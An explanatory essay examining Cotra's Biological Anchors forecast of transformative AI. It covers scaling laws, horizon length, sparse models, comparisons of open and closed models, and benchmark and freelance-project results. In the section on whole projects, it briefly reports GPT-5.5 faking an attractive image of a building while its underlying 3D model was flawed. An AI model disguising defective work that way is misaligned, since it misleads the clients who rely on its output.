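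Even a successful robot bee would leave considerable doubt about the factor, because the budget depends on how much computation a bee's brain does. The budget is enough for only one classifier using Carlsmith's low figures, but for more than 5,000 using his high figures.

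## How training cost rises with model size

Whether a machine needs one brain's worth of computation or ten matters mainly because it affects the cost of training. A larger model does more arithmetic on every example and needs more examples, because it has more parameters to set. If data has to grow in proportion to size, a model ten times as large does ten times the arithmetic on each of ten times as many examples, so training it takes a hundred times the computation.

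Cotra estimates training compute with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the model's FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the horizon length, in subjective seconds. It is roughly how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether a change to its parameters made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α convert parameters into data. The model needs K × P^α data points, each H subjective seconds long.

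Her $200 million estimate for a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does shows how the terms combine. She assumes 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of one hour, about 3 billion parameters, a K of 1,700 and an α of 0.8. Three billion to the power of 0.8 is about 38 million, and multiplying that by K gives about 65 billion data points. Each lasts 3,600 subjective seconds, so training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That costs $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic even for a well-run project in 2020.

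### From computation to parameters

At Cotra's ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second corresponds to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, though her ranges allowed for 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. She leaned slightly towards fewer parameters because models with fewer parameters need less data, which gives developers a reason to use each parameter for as much computation as possible.

A dense language model running at reading pace does only about 10 FLOP per parameter per second. At that ratio, a model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second has 10¹⁵ parameters, about three times Cotra's estimate. By her formula, it needs more than twice as much training data.

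One of her alternative estimates, the genome anchor, keeps the 10¹⁶ but gives the model only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible large brains.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, since it would do millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks do between 1 and 100. She also calculated that, if the idea worked, someone could have spent about $2 million to train a model to learn new video games, but nobody had. Her median for this estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, despite the small number of parameters, because she gave it a horizon of 1 to 32 years.

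### The scaling laws

The exponent α comes from research on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of language models falls smoothly as each of these grows. They recommended spending most extra compute on size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. They also estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid overfitting, which means memorising examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 gives a similar figure, since 8 to the power of 0.8 is 5.3.

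Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion after training over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so each should increase about 3.2-fold when compute increases tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, it beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

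Hoffmann's team attributed much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each update moves the parameters and normally shrinks the updates towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every amount of data. A model measured partway through a run therefore performed worse than one whose run was planned to stop there, so training on less data seemed less effective than it was.

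Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. If a developer enlarges the model but not the data, the second term shrinks while the third stays the same, so enlarging only one of them eventually brings little benefit.

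The exponents a and b determine how much data a larger model should get. The published values were 0.34 and 0.28, which imply that a model ten times larger needs about 16 times the data and 160 times the compute. This conflicted with two other methods in the same paper, in which size and data grow about equally. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which imply that a model ten times larger needs about 9 times the data and 90 times the compute. The corrected formula agrees with the other two methods and with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

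The formula also implies that returns diminish quickly. Making both the model and its data ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and cuts the avoidable part of the loss by slightly more than half. Nobody knows whether the formula still holds at the size Cotra had in mind, because her model would have nearly 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest in Hoffmann's experiments.

### An odd effect on the forecast

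When Hoffmann's paper appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, suggested that it had implications for Bio Anchors. Jacob Hilton replied that the training data needed now seemed to grow in proportion to model size, whereas Cotra had assumed that it grew as size to the power of 0.8. For a transformative model 100,000 times larger than existing ones, this change would raise the estimate of training compute tenfold and make the forecast a few years later.

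This result is strange because the paper's main message was that developers could get the same performance for less. Gopher used only about 6% of the compute that the new law prescribed for a model of its size, and a smaller model would have been a better use of the money. In the comments on *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, one reader explained that Bio Anchors fixes its model size according to the brain. The forecast still requires a "sufficiently expensive model", however good smaller ones become.

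That reader identified a real flaw in the method. A discovery that makes AI cheaper shouldn't push back the date when AI is forecast to arrive. Lowering the estimate of the size needed would fix this. The effect can be much larger than in Hilton's example. Another commenter set α close to 1 and used Hoffmann's amounts of data in a replica of Cotra's neural-network estimate, which raised the median training compute by a factor of roughly 300, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

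### What the factor of ten costs

With an α of 0.8, a model ten times larger needs 6.3 times the data, so training it takes 63 times the compute. With an α of 1, it takes 100 times the compute. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* notes that humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and that making a model three times larger takes about ten times the training compute under Hoffmann's law.

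Training a dense language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Running the model takes two of these, and calculating how to change each parameter takes the other four. A model with Cotra's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens in total, therefore needs 6 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about 10³¹. Without the factor of ten, Cotra would have estimated a model a tenth of the size, which would need a tenth as many tokens and so about 10²⁹ FLOP.

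To price this in 2026, one can use Cotra's forecast that the cost of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2026, up from 10¹⁷ in 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged this part of her forecast pretty close. As a rough check, an H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed and rented for $2 to $3 an hour would deliver 5 to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

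| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Cost at 2020 rate | Cost at 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ | 600 trillion | 10²⁹ FLOP | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6,000 trillion | 10³¹ FLOP | $100 trillion | $20 trillion |

At the 2026 rate, a few governments and companies could conceivably afford to train the smaller model. Training the larger one would cost about two thirds of annual US GDP. The difference comes from the factor of ten, which Cotra chose largely by judgement.

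These prices also apply only if enough chips exist. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about four years to train the smaller model and more than 400 years to train the larger one.

If the larger model kept a dense language model's ratio of computation to parameters, it would need 10¹⁵ parameters to reach 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 10³² FLOP, which would cost over $200 trillion at the 2026 rate.

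### Whether there is enough text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that usable public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for discarding poor text and for training on good text more than once. DeepSeek V4-Pro trained on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the 300 trillion.

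The model with 3 × 10¹³ parameters would need twice the central estimate, which is still within the range. The model with 3 × 10¹⁴ would need 20 times the central estimate and six times the top of the range. Text alone therefore can't provide enough data to train a dense model of the size Cotra expected, even if someone could pay for the computation.

A developer could train on less data than the rule recommends. If the limit were 300 trillion tokens, going from 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would take ten times the compute but cut the avoidable loss by only about a quarter, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula. The developer could also use video, audio, private documents and text written by AI systems. Nobody has shown how much a token from these sources would improve a model at this scale, so it is hard to say how much the limit would hold developers back.

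### Horizon length

The calculation so far assumes that a model learns something from every token. A model that predicts the next word of a document gets feedback on each prediction immediately, but many tasks give feedback more slowly. *Biological Anchors* contrasts playing a slot machine, where the player sees the result in a second, with starting a company, where the result might take ten years.

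Cotra defines the horizon as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change improved its performance. The horizon depends not only on how long the task takes, but also on how rare or noisy the feedback is, how much luck hides the effects of good decisions, and how rarely important situations come up. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Most of its strength was in fast combat, which made up for mediocre strategy.

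In the formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon, H. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, so she divided the range into three parts.

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Median training compute | Cost at 2020 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | $100 trillion |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | $300,000 trillion |
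| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | $1 billion trillion |

Summaries of the report give somewhat different medians. Epoch AI, for example, gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. These differences are small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest estimates. Making the model ten times larger increases the training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

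The short-horizon median matches the 10³¹ FLOP needed to train a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, that covers 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of experience, or about 5,000 trillion tokens at reading pace. The medium horizon would take about 100 billion years of subjective experience, several times the age of the universe, so a developer would have to run many copies in parallel, each much faster than a person.

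Karnofsky's figure of a million trillion dollars comes from this part of the estimate. At the 2020 rate, that much money would buy 10³⁵ FLOP, about three times Cotra's medium-horizon median and a thousandth of her long-horizon median. The model's size alone accounts for about $100 trillion, and the assumption that each attempt at a task takes days or longer multiplies that by 10,000. He reported that the technical reviewers found the treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis.

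### Long or short horizons

Cotra based her argument for a long horizon on evolution. She thought natural selection had probably produced the efficient learning that a transformative model would need, by favouring animals that learned well. Selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, which takes months or years to become clear. Telling which of two slightly different models learns better might take a similar amount of experience.

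Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People can judge a step long before its consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. It might also learn a method from short problems that works on long ones, as someone who has learned to add three-digit numbers can add numbers of any length. And a skill that plays out over years may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra expected researchers to need time to exploit these possibilities, and thought a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

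A real task mixes skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If only 1% of the data must be year-long examples, the average is at least three and a half days. In another of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to about 32 years. A share of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, while a share of 20% gives 4.4 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% therefore multiplies the cost of training by about 150,000, and nobody has a way to measure what the share is.

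AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* discusses measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, of the longest coding tasks that models can usually complete. By early 2025, these were tasks that take people about 15 to 60 minutes, and that length had been doubling roughly every seven months. AI Futures Project guesses that about 90% of training at the time was next-token prediction, and that most of the rest was short exercises such as simple coding problems.

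METR's time horizon measures what a model can do, while Cotra's measures how long a model needs to learn from a change. Still, we wouldn't expect models to have improved this way if they could learn hour-long tasks only from vast numbers of hour-long examples. The result favours the view that models can learn long tasks mostly through short-horizon training, at least in coding, where a computer can check many of the answers. It is weaker evidence about running a company or a research programme, which, as the essay points out, developers can't have a model practise a billion times a day.

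Long examples may also take more compute than the formula gives. In the formula, compute is proportional to length, but in many designs the compute needed to relate tokens to earlier ones grows with the square of the length. Epoch AI found that response times grew with the square of the length for GPT-5.6 but almost in proportion to length for Claude 5, so the extra compute depends on the design.

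### Sparse models

Cotra's conversion from computation to parameters assumes that a model uses all its parameters at every step, though she noted that mixture-of-experts models are an exception. Training these models takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, but it is less clear whether the amount of training data should grow with active or total parameters.

V4-Pro was trained on about 20 tokens per total parameter and Kimi K2 on about 16, both close to the rule for dense models. This may be a coincidence, since developers choose the amount of data for many reasons. The table shows how much the amount of data affects the training cost of a model with 5% of its parameters active.

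| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Sparse, 20 tokens per total parameter | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Sparse, 20 tokens per active parameter | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Sparse, same active parameters as the dense model | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³² FLOP |

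If a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, sparse design makes training 20 to 400 times cheaper. At the 2026 rate, the cheapest version would cost about $50 billion and need no more text than the central estimate of how much exists. But if the model needs ten times the brain's computation, as Cotra assumed, sparse design doesn't save money, because it adds parameters without reducing the computation. It may also require more data to train those parameters.

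### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training adjusts it according to a score. The score may come only after thousands of tokens, and Cotra's H describes this situation. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses a 2023 study that supports part of her formula. Training compute still followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to that for language models, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments. Her use of one exponent and a wide range of multipliers was therefore reasonable, though the study doesn't show which multiplier applies to economically important work.

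However, current models don't learn everything by reinforcement. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that the main stage of a language model's training has a horizon of one token and only the later stages have longer ones. It proposes estimating the compute for each stage separately and adding the results, though its author hadn't yet tested this approach.

For a model of V4-Pro's size and tasks that run to 100,000 tokens, or about five and a half hours at reading pace, Cotra's formula calls for about 600 billion attempts, even counting only active parameters. Those attempts would take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 600 times what DeepSeek used for the main stage of training. If the model has already learned language and coding from text, it might need only 10 million attempts. Generating and learning from them would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the main stage. A billion attempts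 would take four times as much compute as the main stage.

The figure of 10 million is only an illustration, and developers rarely publish the real numbers. The cost of training depends on how much a model still has to learn from long tasks after it has learned all it can from short ones. Cotra's long-horizon estimate applies if nearly everything remains to be learned, and her short-horizon estimate, or a lower one, applies if very little does.

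## Whether smaller models can match human performance

Cotra's formula bases the model's size on the brain's and then calculates how much data the model needs. A developer can also train a smaller model on more data, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. If extra data can substitute well enough for size, a model much smaller than a brain might match human performance, and the factor of ten would be far too high.

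Brains may be larger than a model would need to be, because animals can't easily get more data. To double its experience by adulthood, an animal would have to spend twice as long growing up or take in twice as much information each second. Extra synapses use energy, but evolution can add them, so brains may have become large to compensate for scarce experience. A developer with plenty of text doesn't have the same constraint.

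Rough estimates support the idea that smaller models can match human performance. Cannell estimates that by about age 30 a person has taken in 10¹⁵ bits through the senses, or between 1 and 10 bits per synapse. A dense language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter gets up to 400 bits per parameter, assuming a token carries at most 20 bits. At that upper limit, the brain gets at least 40 times less data per connection than the model, though nobody knows whether the 20-token rule, which was fitted to language models, applies to brains.

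One objection is that brains aren't blank at birth. If evolution counts as part of their training, they have had an enormous amount of data, and limits on head size and energy may have kept them smaller than ideal. Cannell replies that the genome is too small to pass on much of that data. It holds about 6 billion bits, less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses. This is a good argument that brains don't inherit detailed knowledge, though a very good method of learning might fit in far fewer bits.

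### How much data replaces how much size

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to language models can be used to estimate how much more training data a smaller model needs to match a larger one. The table takes as its baseline a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, and shows what smaller models would need, relative to that baseline, to predict text equally well. It uses both the values Hoffmann's team published and the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues.

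| Parameters | Data, published values | Compute, published values | Data, corrected values | Compute, corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1.6 times | 0.8 times | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 333 billion | 2.2 times | 0.7 times | 8 times | 2.6 times |
| 100 billion | 14 times | 1.4 times | impossible | impossible |

Under the published values, a model a tenth of the size needs about 14 times as much data, but each token takes a tenth of the computation, so total training computation rises by only a little over a third.

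On the corrected values, no amount of data would let a 100-billion-parameter model match the trillion-parameter model, because its error from having too few parameters is already larger than all of the larger model's avoidable error. A model would need at least about a sixth of the larger model's parameters to match it, and at that size it would need unlimited data.

Both answers extrapolate far beyond the models in the original experiments, so neither is reliable. But the corrected values fit those experiments better, and they imply that more data alone can't make up for making a model ten times smaller.

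Even using the published values, the smaller model would need about 270 trillion tokens, nearly all the usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues think exists. Developers can repeat text, but repetition works less well for sparse models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense networks with mixtures of experts that had the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion, and found that the mixtures overfit more to repeated data.

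If smaller models match human performance, something besides extra text must be helping, such as better designs, better training or more time to reason.

### Tests that people also take

Several models of known size far outperform people on particular tasks, which is the most modest sense of matching human performance.

BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking scored 60.2% on it, while people scored 29.2%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. A year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.1%. It also scored 94.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which experts with doctorates in the subject score about 70%.

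DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model with about 670 billion parameters, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. The model generated and checked many candidate proofs for each problem, so it used far more computation than a single attempt would take.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted a trend to METR's measurements and estimated that closed models can handle software tasks that take skilled people 8 to 12 hours, with open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. Mozilla's ratio between the two implies that open models could handle tasks of roughly 5 to 7 hours. Both estimates count a task as handled if a model completes it half the time, a lower standard than most employers would set.

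At reading pace, Kimi K3.1 Pro does a ten-thousandth of the computation that Cotra estimated for a transformative model. Models far smaller than ten times the size of the human brain can match human performance on exam questions and self-contained programming tasks, which is consistent with Cotra's view of tasks with quick feedback.

Size still seems to matter on harder tests. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists scores for several models, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the successor to the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash.

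| Test | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.2 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.0 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 42.3 | 65.7 | 58.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 15.7 | 38.1 | 68.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 21.6 | 39.4 | 65.8 |

If V4.1-Flash kept its predecessor's size, it has a tenth of Kimi's parameters. The two models score almost the same on the first two tests, but Kimi scores about twice as high on the last two. However, the developers also differ in their data and training, and OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-6 Astra.

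Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* lists the scores of four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 2025 on an index that combines many tests. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, scored 43, and the largest, with 235 billion, scored 57, a gain of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, by September 2026 the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below the top score on a later version of the index, and the best that fits on one server was 10 points below.

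### What open models suggest about closed ones

Open-weight models of known size keep matching the scores of the best closed models a few months later, which gives some idea of how large a model has to be to get those scores.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight release's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5. By 3 December the gaps had grown to 93 and 177 days because time had passed.

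2.8 trillion parameters are enough to reach Fable 5.1's score with the techniques of late 2026, and Ergo's 1.1 trillion are enough to reach Fable 5's. Neither result shows how large the Claude models are, because Anthropic reached those scores first and may have needed more parameters to do so.

To estimate how many more, one has to assume how fast techniques improve. If the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, a model as good as Ergo would have needed about three times as many parameters 175 days earlier, or 3.4 trillion. That is very close to Li's estimate for Fable 5, but the agreement is probably a coincidence because Li's range is so wide. The same calculation gives about 4.2 trillion for Fable 5.1.

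The lag may be longer than it looks, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. For 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag on its index at four months. If the lag is ten months, closed models could be about seven times larger than the open models that match them, so a closed model that matches Kimi could have roughly 20 trillion parameters.

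Open developers may also have trained their models on the output of other companies' models, a form of distillation. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions complaints that Chinese companies do this with American models. If a smaller model was trained on a larger one's output, its score doesn't show that anyone could have reached that level without building the larger model first. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3.

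Even with generous allowances, these figures are hard to reconcile with the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that Cotra expected a transformative model to have, which is about 100 times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has. If Fable 5.1 were that large, Moonshot would have had to compensate for a hundredfold difference in size in about two months. The argument doesn't cover Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337, or unreleased models.

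### How fast the necessary size is falling

The halving time of about 3.5 months comes from research on capability density, a measure defined in *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to predict how test scores rise with size. They could then calculate how many parameters a reference model would need to match any other model's score. Density is that number divided by the other model's actual number of parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters that scores like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

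"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. The paper measured the density of 29 open models released since 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched its performance with about 35% of the parameters.

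Part of this increase again comes from using more data in place of size. The calculation assumes that the reference models train on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density even if its developers discovered nothing new. The reference models are also tiny, so applying the calculation to any large model requires a long extrapolation.

The trend can't have continued for every ability. If it had, density would have doubled 11 to 12 times between Mistral-7B's release in September 2023 and December 2026, and a model with 2 or 3 million parameters would now match Mistral-7B. It could store about one megabyte at 3.6 bits per parameter, roughly the text of a long novel. No such model exists, and Li points out that even models with 135 to 270 million parameters score close to random guessing on the usual tests.

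Developers have learned to fit more reasoning into a given number of parameters, but apparently not more facts. In Li's data, the scores of open models of the same size rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, but by only 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of short facts. On Li's own questions about obscure facts, the rise was 0.13 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If density had doubled steadily, the rise would have been 1.29 points.

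A model probably doesn't need to be the size of the brain to store enough facts to match human performance. The largest models already store far more obscure facts than any person remembers, and a model can look up what it hasn't stored.

The GPQA trend could still overstate the improvement in reasoning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why models do better on tests than at useful work. Test designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

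Prices provide a rough check on how quickly the necessary model size is shrinking, because smaller models are cheaper to run. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that performance comparable to GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now. If the fall in price came entirely from smaller models, their size halved about every six months. Cheaper chips must explain some of the fall, so the true rate would be slower. But Xiao and colleagues calculated that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 267-fold in about two years, which implies a halving time of around three months. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they can't establish how quickly the necessary size is shrinking. A halving time of six months would still reduce it fourfold in a year.

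### Whole projects

Matching people at every task is a much higher standard, and the clearest evidence that models fall short comes from complete paid projects. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether each model's result is at least as good as the professional's. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

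When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports success rates of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3%. The best agent still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects, but the success rate has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

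Size explains these differences poorly. Fable 5 succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-5.5, which Li estimates is the larger model, though the ranges overlap heavily. The testers also changed how they ran the models. In the round that Fable 5 led, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

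The failures often involve skills that the models have had little chance to practise. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. To do such work well, an agent has to operate professional design software and notice what a client would dislike. AI judges also had trouble noticing this, and scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high. The length of a project was a poor predictor of its difficulty for the agents, which is also evidence against the idea that they mainly lack capacity for long tasks.

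Epoch AI similarly tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

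A model can fall short of human performance by misunderstanding the assignment. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He had thought that models were past this problem. If earlier models had largely overcome it, avoiding it doesn't require a brain-sized network, and OpenAI's training choices are the more likely cause.

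Moonshot's two latest models allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same size. In 17,500 sessions of real work, Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on the average model's results by 5.1%, compared with 0.9% for Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro also made fewer errors when running commands, and users complained about it less. It had extra post-training, and Moonshot had also changed part of the network that relates tokens to each other. K3.1 Pro still ranked 13th among the models tested, so these results don't show that a model of 2.8 trillion parameters can do everything the best closed models can.

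AI is further from human performance in physical work, but size is probably not the main obstacle there either. A bee flies, lands and dodges obstacles with perhaps a hundredth of the computation that Kimi K3.1 Pro does at reading pace. Robots lack good hands, and there is no internet-sized collection of touch and force recordings to train them on. Robots also have to react within a fraction of a second, which gives their developers a reason to use smaller models. A household robot might still need a large model to understand an unfamiliar kitchen, even if a small one could control its arms.

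### Learning as fast as people

Cannell thinks a small network can match a large one by training for longer, but he denies that this makes the two equally intelligent. The larger network learns more from each new example, and he thinks human intelligence, at least at the high end, mostly consists of learning quickly. Developers can also buy more computation far more easily than find more good data. On this view, a small model that passes every existing exam could still be worse than a person at learning a new trade.

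People learn language from much less text than AI models do. Someone who read or heard five tokens a second for 16 hours a day would take in about 3 billion tokens in 30 years. Kimi K2 trained on about 5,000 times as many.

The scaling formula suggests that size explains only a small part of this gap. On the corrected values, even an infinitely large model would need about 2.5 trillion tokens to predict text as well as the trillion-parameter model does after 20 trillion. That is an eighth of the data, but still about 800 times as much text as the person's total. The comparison is loose because people aren't good at predicting web pages. Cannell also warns that the formula describes one kind of network trained on unsorted internet text, and that a much larger network trained on better material might do far better.

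Cannell gives other reasons why people need so little text. They start with years of seeing, hearing and handling things, and then study material that teachers have selected and ordered. By the age of 30, a person's senses have delivered about three times as many raw bits as Kimi K2 got from its training text, though much of that data is repetitive. Cannell thinks this early experience helps with abstract subjects later. He adds that it can't be the whole explanation, because Helen Keller became a successful writer after losing her sight and hearing as a small child.

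Models can also learn from what they read and try during a task, without any change to their parameters. Cotra had suggested unfamiliar video games as a test of this kind of learning. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple games that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures that thezvi quotes. The model's size is secret, but size doesn't explain the difference between the two scores, because the same model produced both.

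These games take much less time to learn than a job does. Kimi K3.1 Pro has a context window of about 1 million tokens, or roughly 56 hours of experience at reading pace, while a new employee keeps learning for months. To do the same, the model would have to keep good notes or its developer would have to keep training it. Adding parameters would not by itself provide either.

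## How training cost was turned into a date, and how the forecast fared

Cotra turned training compute into a date by comparing the price of training a transformative model with the most that anyone would pay for a single training run. The price falls every year because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, while the amount someone would pay rises. The model becomes affordable in the year when the two amounts are equal. Since Cotra had a probability distribution for the compute needed, she could work out how likely the model was to be affordable by any given year.

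### The inputs of 2020

Cotra's forecast used three trends.

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between her estimates.
- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

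According to Epoch AI, she based the 1% cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The figure for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much training each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

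Cotra assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark for image classifiers, but nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need advances in vision, language and movement together. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones, and that some readers would reasonably adjust it towards faster progress instead.

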